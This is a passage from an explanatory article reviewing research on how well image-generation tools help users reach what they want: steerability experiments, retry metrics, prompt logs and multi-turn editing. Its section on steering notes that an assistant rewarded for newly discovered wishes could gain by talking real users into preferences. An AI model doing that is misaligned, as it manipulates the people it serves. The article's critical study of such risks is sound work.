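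*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) represents a goal that forms along the way in a form that a language model can train on. Each goal is a group of trees, one for each aspect of the work, with a general wish at the root and more specific ones on the branches. For example, "includes an animal" might branch into "includes a pet", which branches into "a cat" and "indoors". The goals in the paper's tests contained about 27 wishes on average.

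Each tree starts from a finished work, such as a drawing. A language model lists the requirements the work meets, makes them vaguer step by step, and arranges the results from general to specific. A second language model then plays a user who starts out aware of only a few of the general requirements but will recognise the rest.

Let Iₜ be the wishes the user has discovered by turn t, and R(Iₜ) the undiscovered wishes directly below them. The assistant's reply rₜ engages a wish v, written φ(rₜ, v) = 1, if it asks about v directly or contains a draft that satisfies it. The user's goal then grows:

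Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, v) = 1}

The user can express only the wishes in Iₜ. Someone who knows only that they want a "pet" can't request a cat or answer "what kind of pet?", but will recognise a cat as what they want when they see one.

Near misses also help. If the hidden wish is a cat, a dog adds 0.25 to a running score, and the wish moves up a stage once the score passes a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. One dog therefore has a one in four chance of making the user dimly aware of the wish, at which point they say something like "maybe a smaller animal?" If the wish moves up a second stage, it becomes explicit.

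The reward for each reply is the number of newly discovered wishes, minus a penalty for length:

R(rₜ) = (|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(λ · max(0, L − τ), 1)

L is the reply's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). For most of the training, τ was 250 and λ was 0.001, so a 750-token reply that uncovered two wishes would score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in this way and tested them in five-turn conversations with simulated users. The tasks were stories, articles and SVG drawings (pictures written as code). The scores below are the percentage of hidden wishes each model discovered, excluding wishes that every model found or that none did. The baseline is the best of the models without this training.

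| Task | Llama baseline | Llama with DiscoverLLM | Qwen baseline | Qwen with DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Articles | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| SVG drawings | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Five of the six comparisons show a gain of about 2 to 7 points. Llama showed no gain on articles, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the trained model varying conventions that every article has to follow. In an extra test on ten text-to-image prompts, a Llama model trained only on stories scored 57.8, compared with 53.7 for the best baseline. No model's finished work satisfied more than 39% of the specific wishes it was scored on, so five turns were far from enough.

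The untrained Qwen model shows how an assistant can keep a user fixated. In 91% of the three-turn stretches of its story conversations, it offered only one draft at each turn, and it kept revising that draft while the user hinted that something was off. The best-scoring version of the model alternated more between offering options and developing one of them.

Simply instructing a model to help users discover their goals worked less reliably. It lowered Llama's score on drawings from 45.6 to 40.0, because Llama mostly asked questions that the simulator's rules forbid its users from answering. The drop therefore partly reflects an assumption built into the simulator. A real person asked "what kind of pet?" might well work out an answer on the spot.

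Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the DiscoverLLM version, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, against 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with instructions. If each group had 25 people, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Users of the DiscoverLLM version also spent less time. Some felt it anticipated their needs, while others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised". The study had no image task.

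The formula allows a goal to grow but not to change direction. Kim and colleagues checked this against the 75 conversations and found a real reversal, such as "fantasy" followed by "grounded in reality", in only four. Four is probably an undercount, since they read only the conversations a language model had flagged. The sessions also lasted about 15 minutes, so nobody could reconsider their goal overnight.

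### A test for a settled goal

Asking users whether they know what they want won't settle the matter. One of Liu and colleagues' participants reported no confusion about a task whose first few pictures lacked the cat that was supposed to be their subject. Choices are better evidence, and a builder can collect them in about half an hour per person, spread over two sittings:

1. Make five pictures that differ in ways that matter for the job, such as a lone climber, a family on a hill, a boot, a map and a bear. Show all ten possible pairs and have the user choose one from each, without giving reasons.
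2. A day or so later, show the pairs again in a new order, with left and right swapped. Someone choosing at random would match nine or more of their ten earlier choices only about 1% of the time. Look for circles as well, where the user prefers the boot to the map, the map to the bear and the bear to the boot. The five pictures make ten groups of three, and random choices would produce two or three circles on average.
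3. Go back to the rejected pictures and ask what is wrong with each. Then make new versions, some that correct the fault the user named and some that change something else. If "it looks dangerous" was the real reason, the user should favour the safer-looking ones.

If a user's choices are consistent and their reasons predict the next choice, this indicates a settled goal. If the choices are consistent but the user gives no usable reasons, the user has a goal they can't put into words, as in Polanyi's case. If the choices are inconsistent and the complaints contradict each other (too plain, then too busy), the goal is probably still unformed.

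These cut-offs are based on coin-flip probabilities, not trials with users, and several things can make the result misleading. A user with a firm goal may choose erratically if all five pictures miss it, so it's worth asking after the first round whether any of them comes close. Someone may also consistently pick the prettiest picture without having thought about what the icon is for. Their reasons will usually show this, because they'll mention the colours but never the children or the phone screen.

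As with the logo colours, seeing the options may create a preference. If a third round agrees with the second but not with the first, the user has probably made up their mind between the first and second rounds. That's a good outcome for the user, but it means only the first two rounds show where they started.

In everyday use, a tool's edit history gives a rougher indication of whether the user has a settled goal. Six edits that each make the icon gentler suggest a goal, even if the user never typed "gentle". Edits that go from minimal to ornate and back suggest that the user is still looking, so it would be too early to polish the latest version.

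### Helping or steering

When a tool shows the volunteer three options, it has also selected those options. If the volunteer then wants a family on a hill, they may have discovered something they already wanted or picked up the idea from the screen.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users have no initial direction and that an assistant has more influence over them. They reply that, in their formal account, the assistant can only bring out possibilities that the user is already disposed towards. This is true of the simulated users, whose trees exist before the conversation starts, but it is a disputed assumption about real people because, if Slovic is right, some preferences don't exist until someone asks for them.

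The reward could also cause problems with real users. A simulated user's wishes form a fixed tree that the assistant can't add to, so it earns points only for finding wishes already there. With a real user, it would earn just as much for talking them into a wish as for helping them find one.

Tools can't avoid influencing people who haven't decided. A single finished picture of a mountain also influences the volunteer, and gives them nothing to compare it with. Options at least show people that there is a choice, and people don't always accept the suggestions. On average, Wen and colleagues' participants changed at least one of HAICo's suggested settings in 75% of their refinements. Two participants said they had less agency because they were curating the system's ideas instead of having their own, while two said they had more control than in ChatGPT.

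Guo and colleagues try to avoid the problem by making no recommendations. Their tool, PromptMap, charts the user's own attempts as a branching diagram and leaves the ideas to the user. This suits artists who have plenty of ideas, but the volunteer has none yet and would get only a record of unsuccessful attempts.

Builders can measure how much their tool steers users by randomly showing some an opening set of landscapes and others a set of characters, then letting everyone choose from the same wide selection a day later. If the first group mostly chooses landscapes and the second mostly chooses characters, the opening set strongly influenced their choices. Adding a third group that starts with a single finished picture would show whether offering options steers people more or less than this usual approach does.

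## Testing whether users can reach a picture they can see

To measure intent fidelity directly, a tester has to know what the user wants, and the hiking-club volunteer can't say. The tester can instead show participants a finished picture, the goal image, and ask them to reproduce it with the tool using only prompts. Anyone can then judge how closely the result matches the goal image.

If a participant fails to copy a photograph from a magazine, they may have prompted badly, or the model may be unable to draw that scene. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) ruled out the second explanation by showing each participant a goal image that a model had made and asking them to get the same model to make it again.

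### Splitting the loss in two

Let X be the set of all possible pictures and S the set that a particular model can make. The user's purpose is a function r that gives each picture a score for how well it would serve them, and h is the picture they end up with. Write r\*(X) for the best score any picture could get, and r\*(S) for the best score among the pictures the model can make. The user's total loss is r\*(X) − r(h). Subtracting r\*(S) and adding it back splits that loss into two parts:

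r\*(X) − r(h) = (r\*(X) − r\*(S)) + (r\*(S) − r(h))

The first part is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the volunteer would give the ideal icon 10 points, the best icon the model could make 9, and the icon they got 5. Of the 5 points lost, a better renderer could recover at most 1. The volunteer could recover the other 4 with the present model if they could get it to produce its best icon.

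In ordinary use nobody can calculate this, because nobody knows r and nobody can search through everything in S. A goal image solves both problems. Call it g. The participant has to get as close to g as possible, so a picture's score is minus its distance from g:

r(x) = −d(g, x)

Here d is how different two pictures look to human judges, and d(g, g) = 0. The target g therefore scores zero, the highest possible score, so r\*(X) = 0. The model made g, so g is also in S, and r\*(S) = 0. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and the whole loss is the steerability gap, d(g, h), which raters can estimate by comparing the two pictures.

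A small steerability gap isn't always a good sign. A tool that returned the same green hill to everybody would have no gap, but it would be useless. Vafa and colleagues tested a milder restriction by limiting one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, to one, two or three seeds instead of about 4.3 billion. Participants then got closer to their goal images, but the model came less close to pictures made by other models.

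That experiment also shows that part of the steerability gap is due to chance, since even the exact prompt behind the goal image would usually give a different picture with a new seed. Letting participants choose their own seeds made no significant difference, presumably because they couldn't know which seed to choose.

The formula doesn't show which pictures in S a user could reach with enough effort. *GenCtrl*, a later paper, proposes an algorithm to estimate that set for models that people steer through dialogue.

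### Five tries at a copy

An earlier copying task, *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023), ran as an online game in spring 2023. Players saw a target image and typed prompts into Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the game scored each resulting picture from 0 to 100 for similarity to the target. It recorded 51,026 tries by about 2,250 players at 191 targets. A single change to a prompt raised the score 48.6% of the time, left it about the same 10.2% of the time, and otherwise lowered it.

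The average score still rose from 51.9 to 70.3. But players had help that ordinary users don't get. They could see from the score whether each change had worked, and the game used a fixed seed that Vodrahalli and Zou had picked out of 50 to suit the target.

Participants in the 2025 study had neither kind of help. Vafa and colleagues tested ten models: four versions of Stable Diffusion, two each of DALL-E and Flux, and one each from Ideogram and Luma. They made the goal images by giving each model random captions from a large collection. They recruited 277 people online, who had five tries to reproduce each goal image they were given and saw each result before writing the next prompt. This gave 554 goal images and 2,770 attempts, which other people rated.

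The raters imagined trying to make the goal image and getting the participant's picture instead. They said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts. They would be very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. These are percentages of attempts, not people, so they include first tries, and someone who failed four times may have succeeded on another try.

Trying again helped only modestly. When raters compared a participant's first and fifth pictures, they judged the fifth to be closer to the goal image 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. We would see the same rate if 24% of participants clearly improved and the comparison was a coin toss for everyone else. The rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Luma's Photon Flash. For the weakest models, it was so close to 50% that participants may not have improved at all.

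The improvement was small and came mostly by the third try. The average score on DreamSim, a computer measure of similarity designed to match human judgement, rose from 0.639 on the first try to 0.683 on the third and 0.695 on the fifth.

Interpreting the ranking of the ten models takes some care because each model supplied its own goal images, so users of models that tend to make intricate pictures had a harder task. DALL-E 2 came last for similarity even though its users only had to copy DALL-E 2 pictures.

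### How much of the improvement is luck

Participants' best attempts scored 23% higher on DreamSim than their first attempts, but this doesn't show that they were getting better at prompting. If someone makes five attempts, the best one will probably beat the first even if they learn nothing. When all five are equally likely to be the best, the first is the best only a fifth of the time.

Vafa and colleagues checked this with a baseline that could not learn. They took 100 participants' first prompts and had GPT-4o, a language model, write "different, more detailed variations" of each without seeing the goal image or any of the generated pictures. The researchers then made a picture from every variation and kept the one closest to the goal image. This baseline achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when it had as many rewrites as they had made, and 87% when it had twenty.

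So roughly half of the improvement that looks like learning needed no information about the goal image. That half wasn't all luck, because GPT-4o had instructions to add detail, and a language model can often predict what else is likely to be in a scene. If the participant wrote "a lighthouse", a rewrite that added rocks and waves would often bring the picture closer to the goal image. Rerunning the first prompt unchanged with new seeds would show how much improvement comes from changing the seed alone.

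The other half of the improvement is evidence that people learned something from seeing their pictures. But twenty blind rewrites nearly matched their results when DreamSim was used to pick the picture closest to the goal image. A user who knows what they want could make that choice by eye. Vafa and colleagues then tested a tool that lets people choose between pictures instead of rewriting prompts, and ran a smaller version of the copying test on language models.

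### Prompts that describe the goal better than the result

To test whether participants had simply described the goal images badly, Vafa and colleagues showed raters a prompt with the goal image and the picture the prompt had produced, and asked which one the prompt described better. Raters chose the goal image for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts, even though the model had generated the other picture from those words.

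Suppose the goal image shows three children flying a red kite on a beach, and the participant types exactly that. If the model draws two children, the prompt fits the goal image better than it fits the result, so the model is at fault. If the participant instead forgets to mention the children and the model draws an empty beach with a kite, the prompt fits that picture at least as well as it fits the goal image, so the wording is at fault. The more often raters choose the goal image as the better match for the prompt, the more of the failure lies in the model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models often fail to draw what people describe, even when they are capable of it.

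I would put more weight on the 62% than on the 54%.

 

When a prompt fits both pictures equally well, raters forced to choose will split about evenly, so the neutral figure is 50%. With the ten models pooled, the standard error is about 2 points, so 54% is only just above neutral and 62% is well above it. By the fifth try, participants' prompts fit the target picture better than they fit the pictures the models generated from them. The figure for fifth prompts was 72% for DALL-E 2 but 52% for DALL-E 3.

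The comparison mostly rules out wrong descriptions of the goal image, but participants may still have described too little of it. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from this underspecification, since "a red kite on a beach" fits thousands of beaches.

### What a better model changes

If models lose part of what people write, a better model should help. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps. In December 2023, they randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's default prompt rewriting, without telling them which they had. Each of the 1,893 people in the analysis had up to 25 minutes and at least ten tries to copy one of 15 target images, with an $8 bonus for finishing in the top fifth.

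The targets were stock pictures rather than the models' own output, so both gaps affect the results. But Jahani and colleagues made ten pictures from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, which evens out random differences between pictures made from the same prompt. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that places similar pictures close together.

DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. To separate the effects of the model and the prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts on both models. The table gives each combination's gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

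| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Moving the old prompts to the new model gave 51% of the total gain. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they had the better model. The new prompts made no significant difference on DALL-E 2, which apparently couldn't use the extra detail.

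The even split is an imprecise estimate. The p-value for the prompting half is 0.024, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015. Changes in prompting could therefore account for anywhere from under a tenth to about nine-tenths of the gain.

The study's formal model doesn't explain the longer prompts either. It sets the quality of the result at 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s the user's skill and x their effort. If each unit of effort subtracts k from the user's payoff, the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k) / (θs). Jahani and colleagues write that this amount rises with θ, but under their assumption that k is small, it falls. With s = 1 and k = 0.01, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 5.5, because a better model gets close to perfect with less work. Participants instead wrote longer prompts for the more capable model, DALL-E 3, perhaps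 because they noticed that detail improved its images. The experimental result doesn't depend on the formula.

GPT-4 rewrote the third group's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, without showing participants the changes. These participants still did better than DALL-E 2 users, but by only 0.0069. Rewriting erased 58% of the gain from the better model (95% interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The true loss may be a little larger, because they couldn't completely switch off rewriting in the group meant to go without it.

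In a copying task, every detail the rewriter invents is likely to be wrong, but someone with a looser goal may welcome a few inventions. In the journal version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) added a second experiment in which people designed a logo for an imaginary organisation from a short description. Rewriting slightly improved the results in this experiment. The better model accounted for over 90% of the gain and changes in prompting for about 7%. The two experiments had 3,750 participants in total.

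The logo task is much closer to what the hiking-club volunteer is doing, and its results suggest that a better model will get them a better logo without much change in how they write. But the experiment had no target picture, so it could measure how good a logo was but not whether it was the one its maker wanted.

### Are newer models easier to steer?

Both studies used models from 2022 to 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with people using the models of late 2026. Current tools follow prompts better and can edit an existing picture, whereas each prompt in the studies produced a new one. The 60% and 62% figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for today's tools, but the size of the error is unknown.

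In the closest recent test with people, *AtelierEval* (2026), 24 novices and 24 skilled users wrote prompts to copy target images, among other tasks. They got one try and no feedback, so the test doesn't measure whether retrying helps. An automatic judge checked each prompt and each picture against a list of the target's features, keeping the best of four pictures per prompt. The table shows the percentage of features that were present.

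| | In the prompt | In Flux Pro's picture | In GPT-Image-1's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40.4 | 40.9 | 43.8 |
| Skilled users | 71.3 | 53.3 | 70.4 |

Flux Pro drew far less than skilled users had described, while GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI model now several versions old, drew about as much as they had described. Novices gained very little from the better model because their prompts contained so little detail. This pattern fits the finding that DALL-E 3 users' prompts did not improve results on DALL-E 2, since detail helps only when the model can use it. It also suggests that, as rendering improves, more of the steerability gap comes from what people leave out of their prompts. However, the percentages are totals, so the features in the pictures weren't necessarily the ones users had mentioned.

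Users' comments suggest the same thing. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of tools for exploring surface textures, people who used Google's Nano Banana praised the control it gave them when they could say clearly what they wanted, but their main complaint was having to put it into words.

The best evidence on retrying with newer models comes from a test without human users. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026), one AI model looked at a target image and sent corrections to an image generator for up to ten turns. The 140 targets were mostly charts and geometric figures, with some photographs. The generator also received its own previous picture, as in a current editing tool. Pictures from Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana improved over the turns. Those from GPT-Image-1.5 stayed about the same or got worse, and when GPT-5.2 wrote the corrections, about a third of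 the final pictures were further from the target than the first ones.

So being able to edit doesn't guarantee progress, even for a model that can describe pictures in detail. But the AI judges gave these pictures higher scores than people did. Even the closest match, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of only 0.56 with human ratings of similarity. Agreement between people was also limited (0.48), which is a good reason to use several raters per picture.

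Hakimov and colleagues also found that the amount of improvement depended on how good the first pictures were. When they limited the describing model to 10 tokens a turn, the first pictures were sparse and the corrections visibly helped. With 200 tokens, the first pictures were much better, so there was less to correct. A tool that gets more right on the first try may therefore show a lower improvement rate, so a tester should always report how close the final pictures came to the target as well as the improvement rate.

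### Running the test on a tool

A builder could run a version of the test with about 75 participants. The following design keeps the main features of the 2025 study and adds a few checks:

1. Collect 150 requests that real users have made. Run each one through the tool once and use whatever comes out as a goal image, since picking the nicest results would change the task. Save the prompts.
2. Give each participant two goal images and five tries at each. Turn off image uploads, or people will upload the goal image. Keep every attempt, and ask participants which one they would use.
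3. Make three sets of comparison pictures, with four pictures per goal in each, to match the participant's four retries. For one set, run the goal image's own prompt again with new seeds. For another, run the participant's first prompt again with new seeds. For the last, have a language model rewrite that first prompt without seeing any pictures.
4. Recruit other people as raters. Show them the goal image beside one picture at a time, without saying where the picture came from, and ask how satisfied they would be with it. Include some pairs in which both pictures are the goal image. Vafa and colleagues did this so that raters would know what a perfect match looks like.
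5. Show three raters the goal image with the participant's first and fifth attempts, in random order, and take the majority view on which is closer.
6. Show raters the participant's last prompt, the goal image and the picture that the prompt produced. Ask which picture the prompt describes better, and let them answer "both equally".

In the comparison in step 5, the fifth attempt would win 50% of the time by chance. With 150 goal images, it has to win at least 88 times before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If the true rate is 62%, as in the 2025 study, a test of this size will detect the effect about four times in five. The 50% figure doesn't apply to a participant's best attempt, which will usually beat the first by luck alone. The right baseline for the best attempt is the best of the blind rewrites.

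The comparison pictures, made by rerunning the goal image's original prompt, help show why participants' attempts miss. If these pictures satisfy raters much more often than the attempts do, participants are leaving out or misdescribing things that words could convey. If they do no better, random variation between runs matters a lot, and the tool may need a way to keep a good result. Participants could also exceed the original prompt's success rate, because someone who looks carefully at the goal image may describe it more fully than that prompt did.

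If raters often say in step 6 that the prompt describes the goal image better, the model is failing to draw what people ask for. Participants are learning little from the pictures they see if they improve no more than the blind rewrites do. A builder whose tool rewrites prompts should also run the test with rewriting switched off, since Jahani and colleagues found that rewriting made a large difference.

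### What a visible goal leaves out

Participants in a copying test can see the target picture, so they don't have to work out what they want, and they can judge each attempt much more easily than usual by comparing it with the target. The test therefore covers only two of the four places where intent can be lost, wording and rendering. The volunteer might copy a picture of a family on a hill very well and still not know whether it would suit the club.

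In another way, the test is harsher than ordinary use, because participants must reproduce one particular picture. Thousands of different icons might please the volunteer, but a participant who gets the right family on the wrong hill has partly failed. Words are least suited to highly specific tasks like copying. The 60% dissatisfaction rate therefore doesn't measure how often people's own requests disappoint them, and that rate could be higher or lower.

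A tester could loosen the task by showing participants three pictures that share a subject and a mood, and asking them to make a fourth that belongs with them. Raters would then judge whether the new picture belongs. This would be closer to designing an icon for a club, though participants would still be working towards a goal someone else chose.

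## Measuring the work of repeated attempts

Outside a copying test, where the tester sets the number of tries, users decide when to stop. A builder therefore needs to know how much work went into a picture, as well as how close it came to what the user wanted.

Say the hiking-club volunteer spends 25 minutes on the icon, sends eight requests, looks at 20 pictures and settles for one of them. There are six things worth counting:

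- Attempts are all requests for a new or changed picture, including reruns of the same prompt.
- Time includes the minutes spent thinking and comparing, which a server log shows only as gaps.
- Words written measure typing, though "greener" may take as much thought as a long sentence.
- Outputs inspected are the pictures the user had to look at and judge.
- Abandoned sessions are those where the user leaves without a picture.
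- Results accepted as good enough are pictures the user takes while still wanting something else.

These counts can differ widely. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) draws on one practitioner's 621 prompts and roughly 4,815 images, or nearly eight images per prompt. But some of those prompts asked for a grid of nine matching images, so the ratio doesn't show how often the practitioner had to retry. The counts are also partly estimates.

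Some of the work does not appear in logs. In *When Teams Embrace AI*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had nine pairs of students and recent graduates design stage sets with the image generator Midjourney. Working in pairs helped them with wording, but discussion of how to prompt sometimes replaced discussion of the design. For professionals, the work continues after the tool produces an image. Sun, Jang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 people in creative jobs for *Generative AI in the Wild*, and their account of the process includes checks on quality, trustworthiness and regulatory compliance.

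### Fewer attempts, for better or worse

If the average number of attempts falls after an update, the tool may have improved or its users may have lost patience. A simple model shows how similar the two can look. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a picture the user accepts, and q the chance that a disappointed user gives up instead of trying again. If both stay constant, then:

average attempts per user = 1 / (p + (1 − p)q)

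share of users who get a picture = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

| | p | q | Attempts per user | Users who get a picture | Attempts per accepted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20% | 10% | 3.6 | 71% | 5 |
| Better tool | 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 87% | 2.5 |
| Less patient users | 20% | 32.5% | 2.2 | 43% | 5 |

Attempts per user fall by the same amount in both cases, but twice as many people get a picture they accept with the better tool. Dividing total attempts by total accepted pictures distinguishes the two cases, because the result is 1/p no matter how quickly people give up.

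That ratio can still improve when the tool hasn't. This happens if people with the hardest requests leave first, or if users lower their standards, since p counts any picture they accept, including one they merely tolerate.

*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) reports a study of a system for controlling the variety in a set of pictures. Participants made about as many attempts with the system (typically 3) as with prompts alone (3.5), but some of those using prompts alone had given up early. Comparing only the number of attempts would miss this difference and make the two tools look equally good.

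To find out why people stop, a builder can ask a random sample of them, including those who leave with nothing, whether the last picture was what they wanted, good enough or unusable. A week later, the builder can ask whether they used it. The builder can also rerun the final prompt a few times without charging the user and offer the extra pictures beside the accepted one. If many people switch, they probably stopped because of the effort, not because they were satisfied.

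### Midjourney users in early 2023

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) is the best-known study of real prompt histories, though it is now nearly four years old. It covers 169,620 English prompts without reference pictures, collected from 30,394 users of a public Midjourney channel between January and March 2023. The study grouped consecutive prompts with similar wording into 107,051 "threads", each meant to be one person's attempts at one scene.

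The average thread had 1.58 prompts, but this low number is at least as compatible with users giving up as with Midjourney getting things right the first time. Each prompt returned four small pictures, and a user who liked one could ask for a larger version. Users did so for 25% of prompts, or about 0.4 prompts per thread, so at least 60% of threads had no enlargements. Some of the users in those threads were probably just playing, and others may have been happy with the small version.

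Only 645 threads had ten or more prompts. In these, the prompts grew longer and their sentences more complex, which suggests that people were adding details they had left out. The prompts also shifted towards wording that seemed to suit the model. They repeated more words and contained a growing share of "magic words" such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little about the scene.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think both things were happening but don't estimate how much each contributed. They warn that training the next model on prompts from successful sessions may make it work best with the same jargon, which would push users further from how they normally speak.

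The effects were small. Prompts that led to an enlargement averaged 16.7 words, versus 14.8 for the rest. A classifier given only the prompt identified its group correctly 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study also reports that threads whose prompts got longer started with short prompts, while those whose prompts got shorter started with long ones, and suggests that users were converging on a good length. Part of this pattern would appear even if prompt lengths were random, because a short first prompt is easy to exceed.

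### What newer logs add

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used the image models in Google's Gemini. To protect privacy, the researchers never read individual prompts or looked at the pictures. A language model labelled the conversations, and the researchers published only totals with random noise added.

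The conversations contained 5.2 million prompts, or about 2.5 each. That can't be compared directly with Midjourney's 1.58, because one conversation may cover several pictures.

In conversations about social-media trends, people started over about twice as often as they asked for a small change, even though Gemini can edit an existing picture. Tucker-Ray and colleagues define starting over as discarding the picture and using the same or nearly the same prompt again. But they give "do it again" as an example of a small change, so the distinction is unclear. The totals don't show whether people liked what they got.

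Repeating a prompt isn't always a retry, either. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that even occasional repeaters on the image platform it covered averaged 35.2 repeated prompts each. The study tracked repetition from month to month, so some of these were probably prompts that users liked and came back to.

A company may also want users to take more turns. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest follow-up edits in Alibaba's Qwen App and tested it on millions of users for 14 days. Compared with a version that relied on prompting alone, it increased turns per user by 39.9% and the rate at which people kept the edited image by 16.3%. Zhang and colleagues count both increases as improvements.

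Whether users had to work harder depends on what the second figure is a percentage of. If it is the share of edited images that people kept, and each turn produced one image, the average user kept about 63% more images (1.399 × 1.163). If it is the share of users who kept anything, the number of turns per user who kept something rose by about 20% (1.399 / 1.163). The first result would be an improvement, while the second might mean that people were making edits without getting closer to what they wanted.

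Clicks are a poor substitute for acceptance. An intermediate version of the model was trained on clicks without a check that its suggestions fitted the picture. Clicks on its suggestions rose by 33.5%, slightly more than for the final model, but the keep rate rose by only 7.5%.

In the same paper, the researchers merged consecutive identical queries when preparing their training data, noting that these usually come from retries. This makes sense for training, but a builder who cleans a log this way before counting attempts will remove retries that should be counted.

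### The tool's fault or the user's?

A log can record six attempts, but the user may not know why the first five failed. In *Is It AI or Is It Me?*, Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024) interviewed 19 users of a text-to-image tool and found that they faced two barriers: getting the AI to match their intent and learning how to prompt. When a picture comes out wrong, either could be the cause.

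Two participants in the Varif.ai study wanted pictures of individual doctors but kept getting crowds. One didn't think the AI had understood the request. The other said they didn't know how to make it clearer and couldn't see why the tool kept adding doctors. Neither could check whether the tool or their own wording was at fault.

Sun and colleagues identified comparing several tools as one of the strategies in their interviews. This test is reasonable but laborious, and the tool could automate much of it by rerunning the same prompt several times. If only some of the pictures contain crowds, luck plays a large part. If all of them do, the tool can try specifying "exactly one doctor". If that fixes the problem, clearer wording was enough; if not, the model is probably at fault. The user would then know whether to retry, reword or switch tools.

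### Edits that break what was right

Conversational editing removes much of the typing but adds checking. After asking for a greener hill, the volunteer has to check that the family, the lettering and the rounded corners haven't changed. Each edit can damage something that was already right, so the number of things to check grows as the volunteer gets more of them right.

People look closely at the picture between requests. Zhang and colleagues examined 100,000 pairs of consecutive messages and found that 80.1% of the follow-up edits depended on something in the picture that the previous message didn't reveal. *Non-Markov Multi-Round Conversational Image Generation with History-Conditioned MLLMs* (2026) reports that later turns in real conversations also often refer to earlier versions, for instance to undo a change. Guo and colleagues saw artists revisit old attempts to work out how the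 model behaves, so going back isn't always a repair.

The damage builds up because the model works from its own previous output, including any small errors. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) showed this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, where a picture drifted even though the model was repeatedly told to leave it unchanged.

To measure the effect, they built LME-Bench, a set of 100 sessions with ten edits each. Six edits in each session change a particular object or detail, and four change a property of the whole picture, such as its style or lighting. GPT-4o judges whether each edit followed the instruction and left the rest of the picture consistent with the previous version. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every edit up to a given point had succeeded.

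| | After 3 edits | After 5 | After 8 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 82 | 48 | 9 | 1 |
| Nano Banana (2025) | 67 | 66 | 63 | 56 |
| Nano Banana Pro (2025) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

Within about a year, OpenAI's models went from almost never completing a session to almost always completing one. The three open models that Zhao and colleagues tested completed only 3% to 15% of sessions. Their proposed training method, MT-OPSD, teaches a model to edit its own slightly damaged outputs as if they were clean, and it raised completion rates to between 38% and 52%.

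In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) trained another open model in a related way, and it completed all ten edits in 53 of the 100 sessions. If every edit has the same chance s of succeeding, independently of the others, all ten succeed with probability s¹⁰. A 53% success rate then corresponds to about 94% per edit, so even a high success rate on single edits can leave nearly half of ten-edit sessions incomplete.

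The chance of success per edit fell as edits accumulated. ACEdit's success rates after 3, 5, 8 and 10 edits were 93%, 88%, 73% and 53%, which works out at about 98% per edit for the first three and 85% for the last two. GPT-Image-1's rate fell much faster, from 94% per edit to about a third.

Nano Banana's success rate per edit instead rose, from about 88% at the start to 97% after the third edit. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of its failures to edits of the whole picture, which mostly came early. So GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana need different fixes, and a single success rate for ten edits would hide that.

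Most of ACEdit's 53% also came from the model it started with, which completed 49 sessions without the extra training. The benefit of the training was clearer on a second test, which Dorfman and colleagues built from real photographs, with 252 chains of ten edits to particular objects. The training raised the score for preserving the rest of the image from 3.03 to 3.85 out of 5.

Preserving the picture can conflict with keeping the user's changes. When Dorfman and colleagues also gave the editor the original photograph as a reference, the preservation score rose to 4.08, but the score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80. The editor had started to undo earlier edits. In one example, a stool it had made yellow on the third turn was blue again by the sixth. Even the standard version sometimes lost earlier changes. When it was told to make a hiker smile, it also removed the sunglasses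 it had added in a previous edit.

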